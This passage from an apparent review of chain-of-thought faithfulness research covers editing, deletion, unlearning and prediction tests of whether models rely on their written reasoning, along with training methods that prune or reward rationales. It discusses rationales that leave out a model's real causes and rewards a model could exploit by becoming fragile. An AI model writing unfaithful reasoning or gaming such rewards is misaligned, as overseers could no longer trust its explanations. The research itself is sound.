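One alternative to deletion is to change a step and see whether the model follows the change. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, alter one step of a correct rationale, remove everything after it and make the model continue from there in the same turn, because a model that receives the altered rationale in a new prompt can go back to the question and work out the answer again.

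With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on the exam questions of MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But the errors in GSM8K were altered numbers and operations, while those in the other two were misleading statements, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Misleading statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of continuations on GSM8K, while altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Task difficulty thus seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

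A model that reaches the right answer despite the error may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have read the reasoning closely and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model label the continuations, but the share of non-failing continuations labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the instructions. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use its written reasoning.

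Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, use edits that have a known consequence. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer against a checklist and adds up the points, so changing an entry from true to false changes the correct total. In another, it tracks the variables in a short program line by line and then gives the output. For the largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B, the share of final answers that followed from the written steps was:

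| Task | Model's own steps | Edited steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry marking | 83% | 83% |
| Program output | 74% | 17% |

The model can run the program from the code and ignore the edited steps. Marking an answer without the checklist is hard, and the 12 models averaged only 27% accuracy when they tried. Before the edits, the rationales looked about equally faithful on both tasks, so agreement between a rationale and its answer is poor evidence that the rationale produced the answer.

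*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a task requires enough sequential computation, replacing a model's rationale with text that doesn't depend on it reduces accuracy to what is achievable without the rationale. On such tasks, training can improve accuracy only by changing what the model writes.

These results are more consistent with each other than the scores for the 16 models are. Models depend more on written steps when they can't easily get the answer from the question, so a general verdict on a model's reasoning would be misleading.

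### Answers that look settled from the start

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) leave the rationale unedited. They sample 50 continuations from every point in it and measure how each step changes the chance of reaching the model's final answer. In one geometry solution, a suggestion to recheck the setup had no effect, but a similar-looking remark about the coordinates of point A raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Almost all responses to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, but fewer responses to GSM8K problems did.

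When Du and colleagues turned on thinking mode in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. This goes too far, because every continuation includes the rest of the reasoning. The model may still need that reasoning to reach the answer, just as a person who always gets long division right on paper may still need to write out the steps.

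Reading off the answer after each step has a different weakness, because it can credit a step that restates a result instead of the step that infers it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that is asked to minimise an expression and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the expression is at least 16. The measured probability of the answer was still 0 after that inference. It reached 1 only after the next step, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16," which restates the result.

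### Removing the knowledge instead of the text

Suppose a model has to choose which of four objects conducts electricity, and writes that copper is a metal and metals conduct. Deleting that sentence won't change its answer, because the model still knows the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the fact from the model itself:

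1. Have the model write a rationale and split it into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one sentence's content words less probable, changing only layers thought to store facts.
3. Ask the copy the question again, with no written reasoning.
4. Start again from the original model for the next sentence.

A rationale counts as faithful if the answer changes after the procedure targets any one of its sentences. The evaluation also includes checks for broader damage to the model. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the procedure reduced the probability of the targeted sentence by 43% on average, and 98.3% of answers to other questions in the dataset stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

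Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, unlearning changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of rationales. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the written text did. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and the inserted mistake changed 16.2%. Tests that alter the text may therefore miss cases in which a rationale correctly states what the model relies on.

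Some of the changes could be accidental, though. A rationale passes if unlearning any of its sentences changes the answer, and the rationales had about five sentences each. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning a sentence changed 1.7% of the answers to other questions. If unlearning were as likely to change the answer to the tested question by accident, about 8% of rationales would pass for that reason. On StrategyQA, where 4.3% of other answers changed, about 20% would pass by accident, compared with the 30.7% that actually passed. These estimates may be too high, because some of the other questions depend on the same fact.

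Like deletion, the test can also miss reasoning that the model uses. If the model knows two facts that each support the answer, unlearning one may not change the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound on faithfulness.

A larger limitation is that the method works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, because the altered copy has to answer directly. This excludes every question on which writing the rationale changed the answer, and those are the clearest cases of a model using its text. The test therefore measures whether the rationale matches the model's stored knowledge, not whether the model uses the rationale.

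*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the unlearning test to rationales that failed another kind of test because they didn't mention a hint planted in the question. It argues that a rationale can omit the hint and still be faithful in other respects.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also applies necessity and sufficiency, but to a model's internal features instead of its sentences. It tests features that are active both when the model predicts the answer and when it processes the reasoning. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, and restoring only them recovered all of it on average. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but any that represent the answer itself would pass both tests for the same reason a shortcut step is sufficient.

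### Predicting what the model will do next

A good account of how a model decides should help someone predict its other decisions. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease mainly because of age, it should be more likely to change its answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test this with 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly medical and financial records that differ in at most two characteristics. Another language model sees the first case and the answer, and predicts the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

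gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 35% of the possible improvement (9.6 of 27.5 points). Gains across all 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it avoided taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

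Much of the gain doesn't depend on a model describing itself, since another model's plausible explanation was nearly as useful. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain for GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 points in all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

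Explanations may help partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35% of cases without an explanation and 18% with one. Explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for stronger predictors and by 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

Some explanations in this test also came before the answer, and others came after it. An explanation that follows the answer can't have helped produce it, but it can still be accurate. Mayne and colleagues also tried the reasoning traces of Qwen 3 models instead, which helped too, though less than the shorter explanations meant for users.

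Prediction tests have the same problems with baselines and leaks as sufficiency scores. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a predictor given only the task and the category names matched a classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, and that explanations added little. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" prevented this shortcut but created another, because the best-scoring explanation then just revealed which category each label stood for.

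Mayne and colleagues subtract a predictor's accuracy without an explanation from its accuracy with one, which helps with the first problem but makes the score depend on how predictable the model already is. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to follow its own stated rules raised a predictor's accuracy without the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. This left less room for the rules to improve accuracy, so the gain stayed low even though the model followed them better.

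The positive results may also be partly due to tidy data. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompt to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. They were looking for surprises, so this doesn't show how often reasoning leaves out the real cause.

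### What a disagreement between the tests can mean

The rationale about copper could fail the deletion test and pass the other two. Deleting the sentence leaves the answer unchanged, but making the model unlearn it might change the answer, and reading it helps people predict which other objects the model will pick. The text correctly describes the basis for the model's answer, even though the model can produce that answer without it. An edited checklist could give the reverse result, since the model may follow an entry that contradicts what it learned in training.

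A truthful rationale can therefore score low on necessity, and one that omits important influences can score high. Nobody has yet run all these tests on the same models and questions, so it isn't clear how often they disagree.

Most of the evidence also comes from older or smaller models. The papers by Jia and Mu and by Du and colleagues date from September 2026, but they report tests on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and small Qwen3 models. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only to predict the behaviour of other models.

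## Do models learn better from rationales chosen by these criteria?

A score that poorly reflects how a model reached its answer can still be a good way to choose training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts, here questions followed by rationales and answers. Developers often keep every example with a correct final answer, so useless steps enter the training data. Some researchers try to prevent this by discarding or shortening rationales before training. Others use reinforcement learning to reward a model when its answer depends on its steps.

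### Choosing whole rationales

Wang and colleagues collected about 316,000 news claims that came with a label of real or fake. Three Qwen3 models, with 32, 80 and 235 billion parameters, each wrote one rationale per claim. About 598,000 of these rationales reached the right verdict, and LonsRex kept 200,000 of them, using its scores for steps and perspectives. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on the selection and tested them on four sets of news items:

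| | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of items | 1,000 | 291 | 499 | 359 |
| Share that are real | 50% | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-4B after training | 68.0% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, Gemma2-2B after training | 67.1% | 81.5% | 89.6% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B after training | 68.5% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy, DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B), untrained on this task | 65.2% | 89.2% | 89.1% | 78.9% |

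Training raised the small models' average of accuracy and F1 scores by about 23 points over their untrained versions, which were told to reason step by step. Part of this gain came from correcting a bias. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely identified fake items in GossipCop++, with an F1 score of 17.9 for them. Training raised that score to 69.0 and accuracy from 53.5% to 68.5%.

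The trained 4-billion-parameter model's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 is smaller than it looks in the table, which shows DeepSeek's results with a step-by-step prompt, the worst of the six that Wang and colleagues tried with it. With a plain request for a verdict, DeepSeek averaged 81.5 across accuracy and F1, almost the same as the trained model's 82.1. The trained model's score is still good for its size, but fine-tuning on a task usually helps a lot, however one selects the examples.

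### How much did the selection add?

To measure the effect of the selection itself, Wang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on other data:

| Training data | Examples | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LonsRex selection | 200,000 | 67.98% | 87.11% | 92.28% | 85.03% |
| All correct rationales | 598,000 | 63.85% | 77.58% | 84.12% | 77.72% |
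| Correct ones from Qwen3-32B | 202,000 | 64.75% | 83.42% | 87.17% | 79.87% |
| Correct ones from Qwen3-Next-80B | 197,000 | 65.55% | 80.58% | 88.18% | 77.86% |
| Correct ones from Qwen3-235B | 200,000 | 64.58% | 79.30% | 81.31% | 78.62% |
| Correct ones from gpt-oss-120b | 180,000 | 58.38% | 56.79% | 78.26% | 71.31% |
| Labels without rationales | 316,000 | 50.45% | 40.46% | 77.25% | 65.11% |

Training on the LonsRex selection gave better results on every test than training on all 598,000 correct rationales, by 4 to 10 points. But so did training on the rationales from Qwen3-32B alone or Qwen3-Next alone, which weren't selected for necessity or sufficiency. The full set is essentially the three Qwen3 sets combined, so combining them made the results worse. Perhaps the generators' styles conflicted, or the model overfitted when trained on several rationales for the same claim.

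The full set is a weak baseline. Against the best Qwen3 set on each test, the LonsRex selection's lead shrinks to between 2.4 and 5.2 points. On MultiDis it is 4.1 points, or about 20 of the 499 items. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead ranges from 0.3 to 5.4 points.

The most important missing control is a random selection of 200,000 rationales from the same 598,000. It would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking and how much from using fewer examples or mixing generators. Wang and colleagues also didn't test necessity, sufficiency and the score for perspectives separately, so any one of them might explain the whole gain. The selection may also have changed the average length of the rationales or the balance of real and fake items, so a good control would match the selected set on both.

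The model trained on labels without rationales did strangely badly. On PolitiFact++, it was right 40% of the time, when calling every item real would have been right 67% of the time. It may have learned a superficial cue in the training claims that didn't apply to the test sets. Training on labels is usually a stronger baseline than this. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without rationales on 18 tasks and found that rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of them but raised it by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets.

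The rationales from gpt-oss-120b were the worst to learn from, and they also scored badly on necessity. In nearly half of them, essentially every step lowered the scorer's confidence. This fits the idea that necessity predicts training value. But gpt-oss-120b tends to call items fake, so keeping only its correct verdicts may have left too many fake items in the training set.

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B rate the finished models' rationales from 1 to 5. A lower score is better for misleadingness:

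| | Misleading | Informative | Readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GossipCop++: trained 4B model | 2.13 | 3.69 | 4.21 |
| GossipCop++: Qwen3-32B | 2.30 | 3.67 | 4.05 |
| GossipCop++: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.27 |
| EUDisinfo: trained 4B model | 1.98 | 4.07 | 4.20 |
| EUDisinfo: Qwen3-32B | 2.11 | 3.97 | 4.07 |
| EUDisinfo: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.01 | 4.20 | 4.31 |

The small model beat Qwen3-32B, one of the models it learned from, on all six ratings, but did worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 on five of them. The judge also wrote some of the training rationales, so it may favour their style. None of the ratings measures necessity or sufficiency. The misleadingness rating concerns agreement with the true label, so a rationale like the one about coral bleaching could do well despite its wrong date. Nobody measured whether the trained models write fewer removable steps.

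### Training on pruned chains

Yu and colleagues used a better control. They fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 chains pruned by replacing steps and continuing the reasoning, and fine-tuned copies of the same models on the same chains before pruning. Some of the results, with the average length of the output in words:

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Unpruned chains | Pruned chains |
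| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, CommonsenseQA | 37.6% (751) | 43.2% (1,271) | 47.2% (740) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.4% (1,442) | 81.6% (1,457) | 78.2% (912) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, CommonsenseQA | 41.3% (647) | 40.8% (612) | 47.2% (601) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.6% (1,325) | 82.8% (1,446) | 91.7% (1,041) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, CommonsenseQA | 72.4% (936) | 66.4% (950) | 72.9% (920) |
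| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 85.8% (1,744) | 59.8% (2,043) | 86.7% (1,031) |

They also tested on GSM8K and the 2025 AIME, making 12 comparisons in all. Fine-tuning on pruned chains led to shorter output than fine-tuning on unpruned ones in all 12 and to higher accuracy in 11. However, the largest accuracy difference, 27 points for Phi-4-mini on MATH-500, arose almost entirely because the unpruned chains made the model worse. Compared with the models before fine-tuning, pruned chains raised accuracy in seven cases, lowered it slightly in two and left it unchanged on AIME for all three models. The AIME output was 26% to 59% shorter.

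This is fairly good evidence that short chains can teach a model to be brief without making it less accurate. It is weaker evidence for the pruning criterion, because Yu and colleagues didn't compare that criterion with another way of shortening the same chains. They also checked all the chains by hand for sufficiency, necessity, conciseness and quality, so the results may partly reflect human judgement.

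They also tried pruned chains as examples in a prompt, with no training. The prompt contained three long solutions beside their pruned versions and an instruction to leave out redundant steps. With this prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 96.2% on MATH-500 using an average of 137 words, compared with 93.2% and 599 words with ordinary examples. A prompt that limited each step to five words cut the average to 31 words, but accuracy fell to 55.6%. Qwen-2.5-72B did slightly worse on MATH-500 with the pruned examples than with ordinary ones (81.2% against 84.0%), but better on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA.

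The prompts that asked for brevity had no examples, so they are not a fair test of the pruning. A better comparison would keep the instruction and replace the pruned solutions with ones that a person or a model had simply shortened. Yu and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to the choice of examples and helps less on complex tasks.

### Cutting the end

Reasoning after a model's first correct conclusion is an obvious candidate for removal. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B mark where the reasoning was complete in 4,780 long rationales with correct answers. They deleted everything after that point except the final answer and rewrote nothing. They also trained a much smaller model to predict the cut, which needed about 54 times less computation.

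The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests after fine-tuning:

| Model trained | Rationales written by | Unedited | Cut by Qwen3.5-27B | Cut by the small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-235B | 36.3% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek | 41.1% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 83.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 81.3% | 83.3% | 82.6% |

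The gains for Llama are large, and its responses became about 45% to 60% shorter. The gains for Qwen2.5-Math are doubtful. Most of the improvement from 81.4% to 83.5% in the third row comes from AMC23, a test where each problem is worth 2.5 points. The model solved three more of those problems, while its accuracy on MATH-500 fell. The comparison also lacks the models' scores before fine-tuning, so the benefit of the cuts may come more from avoiding damage by long rationales than from the models learning anything new.

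He and colleagues included a control for length. When they cut the DeepSeek rationales at random points, removing the same amount on average, Llama's accuracy was 29.0%, well below the 41.1% for unedited rationales. Shortening alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. But a random cut often removes reasoning that the answer needs, so this control doesn't show that the cut has to be especially precise. Cutting at the first clear statement of the answer might work just as well.

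He and colleagues also measured the probability that a separate model gave the answer as they added sentences one by one. The probability rose over the part they kept and fell over the part they deleted, which suggests that the deleted text contained many harmful steps. After training on unedited rationales, Llama seems to have learned to keep going. In one example, it went back and forth between 315 and 175 miles until it ran out of space. The correct answer was 45 miles, so in the printed passage the model was repeating mistakes rather than abandoning a correct conclusion.

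### Cutting the beginning

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction*, concentrated on the opening sentences. They found that removing up to four sentences from near the start of a rationale barely changed how probable Mistral 7B found the correct answer, whereas removing later sentences made it less probable. Their method therefore checks sentences from the beginning, during training, and calculates

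verbosity = ln P(correct answer | rationale without the sentence) − ln P(correct answer | full rationale)

Verbosity is a step's contribution to the correct answer with the sign reversed. If deleting a sentence raises the correct answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.82, its log-probability rises by about 0.025. That is the sentence's verbosity, and the method removes the sentence. If the probability falls to 0.79, the sentence stays. A stricter version also checks some wrong answers. If one of them rises from 0.010 to 0.015, its log-probability increases by 0.41, far more than the correct answer's, so the sentence stays. The limit on deletions starts near zero and rises steadily so that the model has time to learn from full rationales first.

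Across three models and five datasets of arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, the stricter version improved performance by an average of 7.71% over training on full rationales and generated about 19% fewer tokens. A method that removes tokens from the start on a fixed schedule, without checking their effect, lowered performance by 21.98%. This is useful evidence for the criterion, although the fixed-schedule method also removes tokens instead of whole sentences.

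Jang et al. and He et al. seem to disagree about which end of a rationale is useless, but they studied different kinds of rationales. Jang et al. mostly used short ones, whose last sentences often contain the result, while the long ones in He et al. continue well past it. Some early sentences may also look redundant only because later ones repeat their results. A model that learns to skip such sentences has to work out those results without writing them down, which may be fine for easy questions but not for hard ones.

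### Rewarding a changed answer

None of these methods directly trains a model to depend on what it writes. Asking for this in the prompt doesn't seem to work. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but necessity barely changed (15.4% against 14.1%).

One proposed reward for reinforcement learning is based on deleting a random step from the model's rationale and asking the model for the answer again. The model gains reward if its answer changes and loses reward if it doesn't. *LIFT* (2025) describes a similar training method, in which replacing a step with an irrelevant fact should change the answer.

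Basu and Chakraborty tested their reward on 200 GSM8K problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | What the training rewards or adds | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Correct answers | −0.343 |
| CSR | Different answers to original and altered reasoning | −0.343 |
| FARL | Correct answers, with unlearning of memorised ones | −0.331 |
| CoSR | Necessary steps | −0.141 |
| LC-CoSR | Necessary steps, with a stability limit | −0.129 |

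They conclude that rewarding steps directly works much better than the other methods. But each method optimises a different reward, and the figures appear to be averages of that reward. Suppose two models give the same answers and both average −0.34 for correctness. If one also receives a bonus for necessary steps that averages 0.20, its total is −0.14, although it solves no more problems. The claim that the new rewards are "2.4–2.7×" less negative is also uninformative, because adding 1 to every reward would change the ratio without changing any model.

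The stability limit is flawed too. It is meant to stop training from making the steps less necessary, by requiring a quantity V to stay above −0.05. But V is an average KL divergence between the model's answers with and without a step, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so no model could violate the limit.

The measured value of V stayed at 0.0000035 throughout training, which is roughly the divergence between giving an answer a probability of 0.9000 and 0.8992. Deleting a step therefore had almost no effect on the model's answers, and the training seems to have failed at its main purpose. Basu and Chakraborty describe the experiment as preliminary and say they still need to measure necessity after training. They would also need to report accuracy on new problems for all five methods.

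### A better rationale or a more fragile model?

Even if the reward did raise necessity, this might not be an improvement. The reward is the same whether the model can't find the answer without the missing step or has learned to give a wrong answer whenever something is missing. A model could number its steps, for example, and answer at random if it sees a gap in the numbering. Every step would then be necessary, however trivial. Double-checking lowers necessity, so the reward also discourages it.

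Changing the rationale in several ways would help to distinguish a fragile model from one that uses its steps sensibly. In the garden problem, the area of the path is 918 − 690 = 228. The two kinds of model should respond differently to most of these edits:

| Edit to the rationale | Model that uses its steps | Fragile model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 228 | 228 |
| Reword a step without changing its meaning | 228 | Often another number |
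| Delete "I need the area of the path" | 228 | Often another number |
| Change the lawn's area from 690 to 700 | 218 | Unpredictable |
| Delete the lawn's area and demand an immediate answer | Often another number | Often another number |
| Delete the lawn's area and allow more reasoning | 228 | Often another number |

A reward for changed answers gives the two models the same score in the fifth row and gives the fragile model a higher score in the third. The edit to 700 is especially informative because it has one correct consequence, as in Somov and colleagues' experiments with checklists and programs. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) trains a small model on pairs of correct and counterfactual chains to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer, and also reports a robustness test with altered reasoning.

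The model's accuracy without a rationale is also worth checking. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with a rationale and 60% without one before training, and 90% and 20% after training. The model now depends more on its rationales, but only because it has become worse at answering without them. The rationales themselves might not have changed.

There is weak evidence that dependence on written steps makes a model easier to mislead. Basu and Chakraborty showed each model its own rationales followed by a wrong answer and asked whether it agreed. Across 11 models, those with higher scores for necessity and low single-step sufficiency tended to agree more often. The correlation was 0.53, but with so few models it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

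Another approach is to reward progress towards the answer instead of sensitivity to damage. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward for each step equal to any increase in the log-probability of the correct answer above its previous maximum. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, 228, starts at 0.05 and is 0.10, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.99 after four successive steps. The rewards are 0.69, 2.08, 0 and 0.21. A later step that repeated the second would get no reward, but the second would keep its own, which avoids the duplicate-step problem.

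This reward does not reward a model for failing when text is missing, but it could give a shortcut step nearly all the credit and might give a plan none. Rewarding steps only for being correct is even easier to exploit. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that models trained this way wrote correct sentences that added no information, so its method also compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalises repetition.
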